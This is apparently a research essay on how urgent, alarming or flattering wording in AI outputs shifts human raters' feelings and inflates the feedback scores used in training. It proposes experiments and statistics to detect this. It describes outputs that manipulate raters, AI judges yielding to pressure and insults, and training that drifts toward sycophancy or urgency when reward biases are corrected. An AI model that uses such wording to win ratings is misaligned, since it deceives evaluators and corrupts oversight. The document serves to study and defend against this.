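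Using more raters doesn't solve this. If individual scores have a standard deviation of 2 points, a tester needs about 20 raters in each group for an 80% chance of detecting a gap of 1.8, and about 1,570 in each group for a gap of 0.2. Even with that many raters, a precise estimate of 0.2 would suggest that hurry hardly matters.

The same failure can occur without this formula. In the earlier example of an answer with ten claims, one of them wrong, raters who checked every claim gave it 3, and those who stopped after three claims gave it 5.8 on average. Suppose the answer opens with "You need to make this decision tonight", and this sentence makes calm raters skim as much as raters with a time limit. Both groups then give 5.8 on average, so the gap between them is zero, even though the sentence has raised the calm group's score by 2.8 points.

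If the urgent sentence comes at the end instead, the calm raters have checked all ten claims before they reach it. They give the answer a 3 and the hurried raters give it a 5.8, so the test shows a gap of 2.8 even though the urgent sentence affected no one.

Audits of existing data can miss the influence in a similar way. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk propose looking for changes in raters' choices as strain builds up, which also relies on differences in the state raters bring to their work. Stable choices would be fair evidence that this strain doesn't bias the labels, but not that raters judge in a neutral state, because strong outputs could leave rested and strained raters feeling much the same. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk expect strain to matter most on prompts about distress, loneliness or loss. Replies to those prompts are also likely to cause strong feelings, so the effect of the replies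 would be easiest to miss there.

### Whether feelings average or add

The model assumes that a feeling caused by the output replaces part of the feeling that was there before. Västfjäll and colleagues similarly propose that a strong reaction to an object keeps an unrelated mood from having much influence on the overall feeling. They support this partly with research in which people average the values of an object's parts instead of adding them up. In one study, each person saw only one set of dinnerware, and those who saw a small, intact set would pay more than those who saw a larger set with the same pieces, some extra good ones and some broken ones. However, people may not combine a mood with a reaction to a text the way they combine the values of pieces of dinnerware.

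Koval, Sütterlin and Kuppens (2016), in *Emotional Inertia is Associated with Lower Well-Being*, give a rough idea of how much of a feeling remains after the next event. They showed ten film clips to two samples of 100 and 202 students, with a short rest after each clip. Students rated their feelings 21 times. On average, a one-point difference in a feeling at one rating predicted a difference of 0.15 to 0.40 points at the next.

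In the model, that carry-over is 1 − w, so these figures correspond to a w of 0.6 to 0.85. The gap would then be only 0.3 to 0.8 points, with a distortion of 1.2 to 1.7. But half of the steps between ratings ran from a film to a rest, and everyone saw the films in the same order, which could affect the estimate. A film scene also probably moves people more than one sentence in a chatbot's reply, so w may be much lower for ordinary AI outputs, and the two groups would then end up further apart.

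Feelings might instead add together. Let d be the hurry that the answer adds to the rater's existing hurry e, so that s = e + d. If hurry has no upper limit, raters who start calm rate the answer 5 + 2d, and those who start hurried rate it 7 + 2d.

| Hurry added by the answer (d) | Score from raters who started calm | Score from raters who started hurried | Gap | Distortion in the calm group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
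| 0.1 | 5.2 | 7.2 | 2.0 | 0.2 |
| 0.9 | 6.8 | 8.8 | 2.0 | 1.8 |

The gap is now 2 for every answer, no matter how much the answer hurries its readers. The gap correctly measures state sensitivity, which is 2 points per unit of hurry, but gives no information about the induced shift d. The distortion is the product of the two. A tester who knows that hurry strongly affects scores still has to measure d separately to find out which answers cause hurry.

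The meta-analysis *How effective are films in inducing positive and negative emotional states?* found that experiments using more film clips produced stronger negative moods, and suggests that feelings may accumulate from one clip to the next. But people who watch more clips also spend longer watching unpleasant material, which alone could explain the result.

Västfjäll and colleagues describe another experiment, in which people listened to a philosophical talk read in a happy or a sad voice. The resulting mood and their reaction to something humorous combined as if added together, and they did not realise that the voice had affected them. This fits the review's proposal that feelings add when the source of a mood is unclear. Raters may not notice quiet background music, but a countdown clock is hard to overlook, so the result of the test could depend on how the tester sets the rater's state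 as well as on the answer.

If the answer's effect on hurry adds to the clock's, the original problem returns when hurry has a maximum of 1. The clock has already put the hurried group at that maximum, so the answer can't move them further. The calm group rises to d, and the scores match those of the first model with w equal to d. A limited scoring scale can also hide an effect, since raters who already give an answer 10 out of 10 can't score it higher.

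Running the test on the plain version as well would help to tell these cases apart. Suppose the clock raises the plain version's score by 2 points but the urgent answer's by only 0.2. The smaller rise should make the tester suspicious, because the urgent answer may be overriding the state in which raters began. Equal rises wouldn't rule out influence, because they would also occur if the effects of the clock and the urgent answer added together without limit. The comparison also fails if hurry doesn't affect the plain version, as in the earlier example where only hurry and the urgent sentence together raised the score.

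Raters under a clock might also blame it for hurry that the answer caused, just as people in the earlier experiment blamed a pill for fear that a message had caused. They might then discount the feeling when they score the answer. If they gave the urgent answer 5.5 while the calm group gave it 6.8, a developer could wrongly conclude that hurry lowers the answer's score.

### Changing the state after reading

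If the tester sets the rater's state before the rater reads the output, the output can change that state again. The tester can instead let raters read the urgent answer, then try to remove the sense of urgency by having them wait or do a quiet task before they score it. Raters might also come back and rate the answer again.

In the first model with w at 0.9, calm raters are at 0.9 after reading. If the tester removes a fraction q of that hurry, the average score becomes

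5 + 2 × 0.9 × (1 − q) = 5 + 1.8 × (1 − q)

Removing half of the hurry lowers the score from 6.8 to 5.9, and removing all of it lowers the score to 5. The table compares the two tests, assuming the delay removes half of the hurry.

| w | Distortion | Gap when the tester sets the state before reading | Fall in score when the tester removes half the hurry after reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.2 | 1.8 | 0.1 |
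| 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.5 |
| 0.9 | 1.8 | 0.2 | 0.9 |

The difference between scores given immediately and scores given after a delay grows with the distortion. This test also works if feelings from different sources add together, because a delay reduces whatever hurry the answer has caused. It measures only part of the distortion unless all the hurry has gone. The calmer score isn't necessarily more accurate, but a difference between the two still shows that the raters' state influenced the verdict.

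Waiting can also change a score because raters forget details or lose interest, so the tester should make raters of the plain version wait too. Suppose the plain version's score falls from 5 to 4.8 and the urgent version's from 6.8 to 5.7. If forgetting and lost interest lower both scores equally, they account for 0.2 of the urgent version's 1.1-point fall, and the other 0.9 comes from raters no longer feeling hurried.

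The length of the wait should depend on how fast the feeling fades. Kuijsters, Redi and colleagues (2016) measured this for sadness and anxiety in *Inducing Sadness and Anxiousness through Visual Media*. Half of their 30 participants saw sad material and half frightening material. Each person came to three sessions, one with a short film clip, one with a longer clip and one with a slideshow of pictures, and rated their feelings every two minutes for eight minutes after each one.

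Two minutes after the frightening material, felt arousal was no longer significantly above its starting level. Some could still have remained, since the group had 15 people and the statistical threshold was strict, but there was little sign of it at four minutes. Unpleasantness generally lasted longer, and was detectable for six minutes after the short clip, eight minutes after the long one and two minutes after the slideshow. Skin measurements suggested that the films kept people's bodies aroused for longer than they reported. A two-minute wait might therefore remove most of the arousal an alarming output causes but leave much of the unpleasantness, although text could differ from film in both respects.

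Kuijsters and colleagues showed participants shifting kaleidoscope patterns during the wait, because people in a pilot had become bored and annoyed with nothing to do. A rating app that froze its buttons for several minutes might make a hurried rater irritated instead, which could also affect the score.

### Verdicts that outlast the feeling

A rater who scores the same answer again later may no longer feel hurried, but remembers the first score and may want to be consistent with it. Andrade and Ariely (2009), in *The enduring impact of transient emotions on decision making*, tested whether a decision made under an emotion can influence decisions made after the emotion has faded.

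The experiment used the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to divide $10 and the other accepts or rejects the offer. If the second player rejects it, neither gets anything. The main analysis covers 51 students who received an offer of $2.50. Before the game, some watched an infuriating scene in which a dismissed employee smashes his firm's architectural models, and others watched an episode of the comedy *Friends*. Students in each group also wrote about a similar experience of their own. Of the angry students, 73% rejected the offer, compared with 40% of the happy ones.

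Everyone then spent about 20 minutes on a dull task with neutral pictures. After that, the students played again in the opposite role, each dividing $10 with a new partner. In a final version of the game, the partner had to accept whatever the student offered.

| Measure | Watched the infuriating film | Watched the comedy |
|---|---|---|
| Anger just after the film (1 to 9) | 5.2 | 1.3 |
| Anger after the neutral task (1 to 9) | 2.8 | 3.1 |
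| Average kept when the partner could refuse | $5.80 | $6.50 |
| Average kept when the partner could not refuse | $7.00 | $8.00 |

The two groups no longer differed in anger, but the students who had been angry made more generous offers. Lingering anger is a poor explanation, since anger usually makes people less cooperative. Andrade and Ariely suggest that students who had rejected an unfair offer concluded that they cared about fairness and then acted accordingly. They may instead have expected their new partner to reject unfair offers too. But that expectation would give them no reason to be generous in the last game, where the difference persisted but was less certain (p = 0.08).

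A student's first decision predicted the later offer, and the film had no significant effect once the analysis controlled for that decision. This supports the explanation but doesn't prove it, because people who care about fairness would both reject a poor offer and make a good one in any mood. The experiment also had no neutral group, so the comedy may have caused some of the difference. The emotion came from a film rather than the offer, but a rater's wish to be consistent should not depend on the source of the original feeling.

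Remembering the first score could make a second rating hard to interpret. Suppose raters felt hurried by an urgent answer and gave it 6.8. The hurry has now gone and they would otherwise give it 5, but they remember the first score and settle halfway, at 5.9. They would also give 5.9 if they had forgotten the first score and still felt half the hurry. If they repeated the first score exactly, the test would not detect the distortion.

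A tester can keep raters from defending an earlier score by having each rater score the answer only once. Everyone reads the urgent answer, but a randomly chosen half scores it immediately and the other half scores it after a delay. The tester then compares the two groups' average scores. This requires more raters than asking each person to score the answer twice.

Other research supports withholding the first verdict. In *When Do Incidental Mood Effects Last?*, Pocheptsova and Novemsky (2010) found that an unrelated mood affected people's later judgments of an object only if something had prompted them to evaluate it at the time. The press summary *Moody memories?* (2009) describes one of their experiments. Some participants read an upsetting story about the treatment of pregnant horses before seeing a painting. Half of the participants rated the painting immediately, and those in a bad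 mood rated it lower. Five days later, the researchers asked everyone how much they would enjoy having a poster of the painting at home. The earlier mood had no effect on the answers of people who had not rated the painting when they first saw it.

Paid labellers know they will have to score the answer, so they may form a verdict while reading, even if the app doesn't let them enter it yet. Andrade and Ariely describe an experiment by Ottati and Isbell in which people in an induced mood learned about a political candidate they knew they would have to evaluate. The mood still influenced their judgment a week later, perhaps because they had formed an impression at the time and remembered it. A tester could ask people to read the answer for another purpose, such as planning a budget, and reveal the rating task only after the delay. This would work once or twice with each person before they came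 to expect the rating task.

It may also be a mistake to warn raters after the wait that the answer could have hurried them. Pocheptsova and Novemsky found that people's later judgments showed no effect of mood until they were reminded of what had caused it. They then assumed the mood had affected them and distorted their judgments by correcting for an influence that wasn't there. Similarly, a rater who had calmed down and would have given the urgent answer a 5 might give it a 4 after the warning.

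A stable score on re-rating also doesn't rule out influence through the rater's state. *In Search of Homo Economicus* (Lee, Amir and Ariely, 2009) reports five experiments in which people who relied more on their emotional reactions made more consistent choices between products. A rater who rereads a flattering answer may feel the same pleasure each time and so give it the same score.

### Hurry, alarm and praise after a delay

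How well a delay works should depend on how the output affected its reader. None of these experiments measured how quickly the urgency or pleasure caused by an AI output fades, so what follows is mostly prediction.

A delay seems best suited to detecting the effect of hurry, because it gives the rater the time they felt they lacked. But a rater who has calmed down still hasn't checked the claims they skipped. In the ten-claim example, a rater who read three claims and missed the mistake would still give the answer 7 after a rest if they didn't look at it again, but would give it 3 if they had the text and enough time to check every claim. Rereading would also expose them to the urgent sentence again, so the tester could hide that sentence the second time. A lower score would then reflect better checking as well as less hurry, and the tester would need to record which claims each rater checked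 to separate the two.

A delay may not work at all if the rater believes the deadline. If the planner thinks the decision has to be made tonight, watching kaleidoscope patterns for ten minutes will use up time and may make them feel more hurried. The tester would first have to tell them that there is no deadline, but that would change a belief as well as a feeling, and the planner might mark the answer down for including a false deadline. A delay should be easier to interpret with labellers, who have no lease to sign, but they are also less likely to have felt hurried.

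The film study gives some reason to expect that arousal from an alarming answer will fade quickly and unpleasantness more slowly. A single warning of ruin is weaker than a frightening scene, so its effect may fade sooner. But unlike someone who has finished watching a film clip, the planner still has a shop to worry about, and may spend the wait imagining failure and return more frightened. Some of that worry comes from having only five months of savings, which is also in the plain version, so the useful measure is how much further the score falls for the alarming answer than for the plain one.

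A short wait might increase the effect of alarm. Fear may fade into a vague mood without an obvious source, as Västfjäll and colleagues suggest strong emotions often do. A rater could set aside the fear immediately after reading and, five minutes later, mistake the remaining unease for a judgment about the lease. A tester could look for this by randomly assigning raters to different delays, such as none, two minutes, ten minutes and a day. With only one delay, the tester might measure the effect when it is strongest or after it has disappeared.

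Nobody should impose a delay when a warning calls for immediate action. A person with a gas leak needs to leave, and a researcher can ask for a rating afterwards. When someone is asked to approve an AI agent's payment before a deadline, a short pause does little harm if the deadline is false but could be expensive if it is real, so the software should check the deadline before imposing a pause.

Delaying the rating is least useful as a test when the influence is praise. A compliment probably causes only a mild lift in mood, which should fade quickly. Andrade and Ariely describe a field study by Isen and colleagues in which a small free gift made people more willing to help a caller, an effect that had weakened after 20 minutes. But praise can also leave the planner believing that they are unusually careful and that the system is perceptive, and both beliefs can outlast the good mood. If the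 score for the answer containing the compliment doesn't fall after a day, it may depend on those beliefs, or the planner may feel pleased again each time they remember the compliment.

It would be more informative if the praised answer's score fell by more than the plain version's. That would suggest that part of the original score depended on something temporary, plausibly mood. But the planner might also have reconsidered whether the compliment was sincere, in which case their opinion of the system would have changed along with their mood. The tester can't use a delay to tell these explanations apart without also measuring how the planner feels.

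## Tests that start from the output

Instead of setting the rater's state from outside, the tester can vary the output. The tester randomly gives raters either the urgent bicycle-shop answer or its plain version, leaves their starting mood alone, and measures the effect of the added wording. The urgent answer almost passed the earlier test, with a gap of only 0.2 points, but it would be easy to detect here. If the tester measured hurry, calm raters would be at 0.9 after the urgent answer and at 0 after the plain version. With this kind of test, strong influence is easier to detect than weak influence.

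### Measuring the rater before and after reading

The most direct way to estimate the induced shift is to measure each rater's state before and after reading, then compare the change between the two versions. Raters can report on a questionnaire how good, tense or hurried they feel. Software can record how long they read and which figures they checked, and sensors can record heart rate or sweating.

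A test needs a comparison group because people's moods change during a session anyway. In *A phenomenon of AI-conformity*, Venerina, Koch and colleagues (2026) asked 165 people to answer 18 moral dilemmas, such as whether to sacrifice one life to save several. One group answered alone. Another joined a video call with six actors, who posed as fellow participants and gave scripted answers. Two more groups heard answers from what they believed was an AI system, either with no explanation or with a sentence or two of reasoning. On 12 of the dilemmas, the scripted answers went against the usual view. The AI system that gave reasons swayed people about as much as the actors did, and more than the one that gave only answers.

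Participants filled in a mood questionnaire before and after the session. Their positive feelings fell by 0.28 standard deviations and their negative feelings rose by 0.26, with no significant difference between the four groups. People who had answered alone felt worse too, so the dilemmas probably caused most of the change. A tester who had studied only the AI groups might have attributed it to the AI system.

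The lack of a difference doesn't show that the groups felt the same. Each had only 41 or 42 people, and comparing two groups of that size has an 80% chance of detecting a difference only if it is at least about 0.6 standard deviations. People also completed the second questionnaire after all 18 dilemmas, when their feelings about any one answer could have faded. The actors evidently put people under pressure that the mood scores didn't reveal. In interviews, some people who had faced the actors described anxiety, frustration and fear of being judged. Across that group, 56% of spoken answers differed from what the same people wrote privately, compared with less than 3% in the AI groups.

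Asking raters about a feeling can also change their verdict, because it draws their attention to the feeling. In the earlier exam experiments, telling participants to notice their emotions changed how those emotions affected their attitudes. To check for this effect, a tester can ask a random half of the raters about their state and compare the two halves' scores. Asking after the verdict avoids the problem, but raters may then feel pleased because they have just decided that the answer was good.

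A rater's behaviour is hard to interpret. A short reading time may mean that the rater felt hurried or that the answer was clear. Testers learn more by putting the same wrong figure in both versions and counting how many raters find it, because they then know what a careful reader should have noticed. However, a calm rater may also check less if they believe the deadline. Heart rate and sweating can reveal arousal without the tester having to ask about it, but they don't distinguish fear from excitement, and they may also rise because a text takes effort to read.

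### What raters can say about their own choices

*Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026) gives a reason to distrust what raters say when asked whether a deadline or compliment influenced them. Fifty people each compared 20 pairs of AI answers, as preference labellers do, and picked the better answer in each pair. For four of the pairs, the software then presented the rejected answer as their choice and prompted them to justify it.

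Participants objected to 9% of the 200 swaps, and 39 of the 50 never objected. Most wrote justifications for a choice they hadn't made, and these were as long as the genuine ones and took as long to write. One participant chose an answer that said Lucifer was called the "morning star" because of the brightness of Venus. When shown the other answer, which wrongly described Lucifer as a planet, the participant praised its information as "specific and accurate".

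About 40% of these people showed some awareness of the swaps, and nine who never objected during the task described the manipulation afterwards. The page asking for a justification showed only one answer, so participants couldn't compare it with the other. But whether people failed to notice or chose not to object, their written reasons were a poor record of why they had chosen. Wu cites an older study by Nisbett and Wilson in which people preferred the rightmost of four identical pairs of stockings to the leftmost by almost four to one, but none of them mentioned its position.

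These studies concern people's reasons and past choices, not their present feelings. Raters can notice directly that they feel rushed, so a rater who says "I feel rushed" gives useful evidence that the output changed their state. A rater who says "the deadline didn't affect my score" is making a claim about cause, which is weak evidence of what influenced the verdict.

### Judging something unrelated

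An output that changes the rater's state may also affect how they judge the next thing they see. A tester could have raters read either the praising or the plain version of the bicycle-shop answer and then rate a landscape photograph. If those who read the praise rate the photograph higher, the compliment changed more than their opinion of the answer. Raters who believe encouragement is useful to shop owners could score the answer higher for that reason, but the belief gives them no reason to score a photograph higher.

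The second item should suit the suspected state. A photograph may reveal a good mood, but hurry would probably show more clearly in a proofreading task with planted errors. Raters should complete the second item before they score the answer, because otherwise they may use their first score as a reference point for the second. If the item takes long enough for the feeling to fade, one group can complete it while another scores the answer immediately.

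The feeling an answer produces may influence that answer's score even if the rating of the unrelated photograph doesn't change. A rater pleased by a compliment has a good reason to set that pleasure aside when rating the photograph, but not when rating the answer that contained the compliment. A frightening answer could also make the photograph seem more pleasant than usual by contrast.

A changed belief may also explain a change in the second judgment. In the experiment by Smith and colleagues, people's trust in AI assistants in general had fallen on nearly every measure by the end. Another AI answer would therefore be a poor choice of unrelated item, because raters might mark it down for what the first answer taught them about AI systems. Even a photograph could have this problem, since a rater told they have excellent judgment may trust their own taste more.

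### A plain version that keeps the content

Comparing an output's score with the score of a plain version gives the total effect of the flattering, urgent or alarming wording, but only if the editing changes nothing else. Changing "Leave the house now" to "You may wish to leave the house" removes an instruction as well as an urgent tone. Deleting "You need to make this decision tonight" also removes a claim about when the decision is due.

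The tester can avoid some of these mistakes by asking people who won't rate the answers to list the claims in each version, without telling them which version is plain. A claim that appears in only one list shows where the editing went too far. The tester can also have several people write plain versions independently, because a result that appears with only one writer's versions may depend on how that person rewrote the answer.

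When tone and claim are hard to separate, the tester can vary them independently. Suppose half the answers say that the decision is due tonight and half don't. Within each half, some use a flat tone and some use an urgent one, such as "Listen carefully, because this is critical!" The scores might be:

| | Flat tone | Urgent tone |
|---|---|---|
| No deadline mentioned | 5.0 | 5.3 |
| Deadline mentioned | 5.9 | 6.8 |

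The deadline alone adds 0.9 points and the tone alone adds 0.3. Together they add 1.8, which is 0.6 more than the sum of their separate effects. Comparing only the first and last answers would have shown the 1.8-point increase, but not how much of it came from the deadline, the tone, or the combination of the two.

A tester could switch praise, urgency and alarm on or off separately, which gives eight versions of each answer. Half the raters would see praise and half wouldn't, and the same would be true of urgency and alarm, so one group of raters could serve for all three comparisons. This is called a factorial design. *Are LLMs Vulnerable to Preference-Undermining Attacks (PUA)?* (An, Song and colleagues, 2026) used a larger one to study how language models respond to different ways of asking the same question.

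A factorial design still can't show whether an effect passed through the rater's state. It also depends on being able to remove the tone without removing information. A gas warning rewritten in a flat tone may be worse because readers use the urgency to judge how quickly to act.

### Telling raters about the feeling

A tester can also change how raters interpret a feeling. All raters read the same urgent answer, but a randomly chosen half first see a notice such as "The wording of this answer makes some people feel rushed." If raters tend to count feeling rushed in the answer's favour, some who see the notice may discount that feeling and give a lower score.

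The notice may also lower the score by making raters suspicious of the answer. In the experiment by Smith and colleagues, people who saw warnings rated the agent and its advice less favourably on all ten measures. Their average trust in its good intentions was 3.5 on a seven-point scale, compared with 5.0 among people who saw none. They even thought it less capable. The agent was manipulative, so some of this distrust was deserved. But no group saw warnings about an honest agent, so the experiment can't show how much distrust the warnings alone would cause.

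A tester should therefore show the same notice to some raters of the plain version. If the notice lowers the urgent answer's score from 6.8 to 5.6 and the plain version's from 5.0 to 4.8, general suspicion could account for 0.2 points of the urgent answer's fall. The remaining 1.0 point is more likely to reflect discounting, though it could still include extra suspicion of the urgent wording, because the notice more obviously fits the urgent answer.

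A tester can also give raters a cause for their feelings outside the answer, as the experimenters did when they told people that a room or a pill would affect how they felt. The tester might tell some raters that the lighting makes some people tense, and tell others that it makes people calm. If the first notice lowers the urgent answer's score and the second raises it, suspicion of the answer is a poor explanation for the difference. This method suits a laboratory better than routine labelling because the tester has to lie about the lighting and explain the deception afterwards.

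If either notice left the score unchanged, the result would be hard to interpret. The feeling may not have affected the score, but some raters may have believed it was justified and kept counting it, and others may have tried to ignore it and failed.

### A judge who never sees the original wording

If reading an urgent answer changes the rater's state, one person could summarise its claims neutrally and a second could score the summary. The tester then compares that score with those of raters who read the original. The second person may still worry about the shop's finances but won't see the added urgent language. Splitting an answer into small parts for separate raters would also limit how much of it each person sees.

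A summary loses legitimate qualities, such as clear explanations and useful detail, along with the suspect ones, so the tester should summarise the plain version too. Suppose the urgent answer scores 6.8 and its summary 5.1, while the plain version scores 5.0 and its summary 4.8. Summarising lowers the urgent answer's score by 1.7 points and the plain version's by only 0.2, so the wording accounts for about 1.5 of the 1.8 points between the original versions. Some of that may still be a direct effect, for example because raters took the urgent tone as a sign of expertise. The person writing the summary has to read the original and, if it frightens them, may overemphasise the danger.

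Recent experiments suggest that AI judges also respond to pressure, which weakens the case for using one as a cheaper comparison that might read the original without getting hurried or pleased as a person does. Wu had fifteen language models choose between pairs of answers, then told them that the other answer was much better and that they should reconsider. Among the thirteen models for which the test ran correctly, the median model changed its choice 91.4% of the time. Nine of the fifteen almost always objected when someone calmly misstated their choice, so forgetting can't explain the changes for most of the models.

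An and colleagues found a similar result. They added orders, insults, promises of approval for compliance, or demands to ignore conflicting evidence to multiple-choice questions, without changing the questions themselves. The models then gave more wrong answers and deferred more often to wrong answers the user suggested. Demands to ignore evidence had the largest effect. More advanced models were sometimes more susceptible, and some of the other phrasings had opposite effects on different models.

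In both studies the pressure came from the user, not from the answer a model was judging, so neither shows that a compliment inside an answer raises an AI judge's score. A demand to ignore evidence is also an instruction as well as a tone. But the studies do show that a tester can't assume an AI judge ignores tone. Before relying on one, the tester should have it score both the urgent answer and the plain version. An AI judge that learned from human ratings may also have learned to favour compliments. If so, its agreement with human raters would be weak evidence about whether praise had influenced those raters.

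### Why a measured state isn't yet a cause

Suppose the alarming answer frightens raters more than its plain version does, and the most frightened raters give it the highest scores. This doesn't show that fear raised the scores, because the tester randomised only the text. Acharya, Blackwell and Sen (2018) warn in *Analyzing causal mechanisms in survey experiments* that asking people about such an intermediate step brings non-random data into a randomised experiment, so the people who report the feeling may differ from the others in ways nobody measured.

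An extreme example shows how misleading this can be. Half the raters have run a business, and half haven't.

| Raters | Fear after the alarming version | Fear after the plain version | Score for either version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Have run a business | 1 | 0 | 7 |
| Have not run a business | 0 | 0 | 5 |

In this example, fear has no effect on anyone's score, and both versions average 6. But among raters of the alarming version, the frightened ones score it 2 points higher than the others. The alarming version also raises average fear by 0.5. A standard mediation analysis multiplies these figures to estimate an effect through fear of 0.5 × 2 = 1 point. Because the total effect is zero, it then estimates a direct effect of −1. Both effects are actually zero. The tester could avoid this mistake by recording raters' business experience and adjusting for it, but they can't adjust for a characteristic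 they haven't thought of.

Imai, Tingley and Yamamoto (2013), in *Experimental designs for identifying causal mechanisms*, state the assumption that would make the standard analysis valid. Let T be the version a rater reads, M their state after reading it, and X their recorded characteristics. Let Y(t′, m) be the verdict they would give if they read version t′ in state m. Sequential ignorability requires that

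Y(t′, m) ⊥ M | T = t, X = x

where ⊥ means "is independent of". In words, among raters who read the same version and have the same recorded characteristics, the state each one ended up in must be as good as random. Randomising the text doesn't guarantee this, and the data can't confirm it.

Even a complete record of raters' backgrounds may not be enough. The warning of ruin might convince some raters that the system is experienced, and this belief might raise both their fear and the score they give. According to Imai and colleagues, the standard analysis can't allow for a common cause that arises after raters read the text, even if the researcher measures it. They also show that when the state and the verdict are both yes-or-no measures, an experiment that randomises only the text can't establish whether the effect through state is positive or negative without a further assumption, however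 many raters take part. Researchers can still calculate how badly the assumption would have to fail to change their conclusion.

Imai and colleagues propose experiments that manipulate the rater's state as well as the text. In their parallel design, the tester randomly divides raters between two experiments. The first randomises only which version a rater sees, and the second also sets the rater's state. The method of setting the state must affect the verdict only through that state, which may require keeping raters unaware of the method. To estimate how much the text affects the verdict through the rater's state, the tester must also assume that the state has the same effect with either version. That would be false if, as in an earlier example, the score rose only when a hurried rater read the urgent sentence.

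The crossover design comes closest to observing the imagined verdict V(o, S(o′)). A rater first reads the plain version (o′), and the tester records their state. The rater then reads and scores the urgent version (o) while the tester holds their state at the recorded level. Imai (2022) notes in *Experiments and Causal Mechanisms* that the first reading must not affect the second. It probably will when the two answers are nearly identical, because the rater can see which sentence is new. It is also hard to see how a tester could keep a rater exactly as calm as before while they read that the decision is due tonight.

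Because nobody can set a mood exactly, Imai and colleagues also describe designs that only nudge it. In a six-group version from *Causal Mechanisms* (Imai, 2011), the tester randomly assigns one of two texts, then randomly nudges the rater's state up, down or not at all. Imai's example builds on an experiment by Brader and others, in which a negative news story with a picture of a Latino immigrant made readers more anxious and more opposed to immigration. He proposed nudging people by having them write about their own lives in a way that encouraged anxiety.

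Raters could similarly write about a time when they felt rushed. The results would apply only to people whose state this nudge changes. A very urgent answer may leave few such people, since it can override a mild nudge as easily as it overrides a countdown clock. Writing about a rushed decision might also remind raters of one they regret, which would change their verdict for a reason other than feeling rushed.

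Bullock, Green and Ha (2010), in *Yes, but what's the mechanism?*, welcome experiments on mediators but warn that they can't overcome some of the problems of mediation analysis. One problem is that people respond differently. Suppose an alarming answer raises fear by 0.6 in half the raters, whose scores don't depend on fear. It doesn't frighten the other half, whose scores would rise by 0.6 for each unit of fear. On average, fear rises by 0.3 and each unit of fear raises the score by 0.3. Multiplying these suggests that the answer raises scores by 0.09 through fear, but the true effect is zero for every rater, because no rater was both frightened and influenced by fear.

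### How many raters the tests need

Suppose now that raters do respond alike, so that multiplying the two averages gives the right answer. The effect on the verdict is then much smaller than the effect on the state, and far harder to detect. For a comparison of two equal groups, with an 80% chance of detecting a real difference and a 5% two-sided error rate, the number of raters in each group is about

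n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / d² ≈ 15.7 / d²

where d is the difference in standard deviations. The 1.96 comes from the error rate and the 0.84 from the 80% chance. Suppose the urgent wording shifts the state by 0.3 standard deviations, each standard deviation of state moves the verdict by 0.3, and the wording has no direct effect. The verdict then shifts by 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09.

| What the tester wants to detect | Difference in standard deviations | Raters per group |
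|---|---|---|
| The wording changes the rater's state | 0.3 | about 174 |
| The wording changes the verdict by changing the state | 0.09 | about 1,936 |

The second test needs eleven times as many raters as the first. A study with 200 raters in each group could show convincingly that an answer hurries people but miss the resulting rise in their scores. Smith and colleagues planned for a difference of 0.35 standard deviations, which required about 130 people per group, and recruited nearly twice that number. An experiment as large as theirs would have only about a one-in-six chance of detecting a difference of 0.09 standard deviations.

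Such a small shift could still matter in training. If scores follow a bell curve, it corresponds to a lead of about 0.10 in the Bradley–Terry model, close to the 0.12 lead that training enlarged in the earlier example.

Testers can somewhat reduce the number of raters they need. If raters' states before and after reading have a correlation of 0.6, adjusting for the first measurement cuts the number from 174 to about 111. Testers also need fewer raters if each one scores many different answers, with software choosing the version at random each time, but the hurry a rater feels after one answer may affect their score for the next.

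### Checking the trained model's own outputs

A developer who finds that compliments raise scores might subtract the extra reward for them and use the old test answers to check that it is gone. That check can succeed while training makes another problem worse. Suppose the reward model gives an extra 0.12 to praising answers and to urgent ones, no answer is both, and training again uses β = 10.

| Type of answer | Starting model | After training with both extras | After training without the extra for praise |
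|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 70% | 41% | 57% |
| Praising | 20% | 39% | 16% |
| Urgent | 10% | 20% | 27% |

Removing the reward for praise makes urgent answers more common, although the reward for urgency hasn't changed. The correction looks like a complete success on the fixed test answers. If the starting model had been urgent in only 0.1% of its answers, the trained model would be urgent in about 0.3%, and the scores on the test answers would be the same.

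In *Reward Bias Substitution* (May 2026), Lamparth, Fein and colleagues proved that scores on a fixed set of answers can be identical whether a correction removes a bias, shifts training towards another one or goes too far. This holds even if the evaluator knows the true quality of every answer in the set, because the set doesn't include what the model produces after training with the corrected reward.

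In one experiment, researchers trained a small language model with a penalty for long answers. As the penalty increased, average length fell from 204 to 170 tokens. But the model's average stated confidence also rose from 0.80 to 0.84, while its accuracy on open-ended factual questions fell from 56% to 41%. Training without the penalty caused neither change. Accuracy on a multiple-choice test stayed the same, so a developer who ran only that test would have missed the damage. The researchers found no significant increase in sycophancy, and they didn't test urgency or alarm.

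Lamparth and colleagues prove that outputs from the models trained before and after a correction are enough to tell the outcomes apart, provided the evaluator measures true quality and every irrelevant feature that might change. These conditions are hard to meet for business advice or letters of condolence. In practice, they recommend tracking at least length, confidence and sycophancy in outputs selected or trained with the corrected reward, using more than one starting model. They examined 30 published works on correcting such biases, and none reported all the evidence needed to show that a correction had succeeded.

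To test for flattery, urgency and alarm, researchers can take new answers from the trained model, write plain versions of them and give both to new raters. Searching the new answers for compliments and deadlines found in earlier ones would miss any wording that had replaced them. Measuring raters' hurry, fear and pleasure can reveal that a new phrase affects them before anyone has thought to list it.
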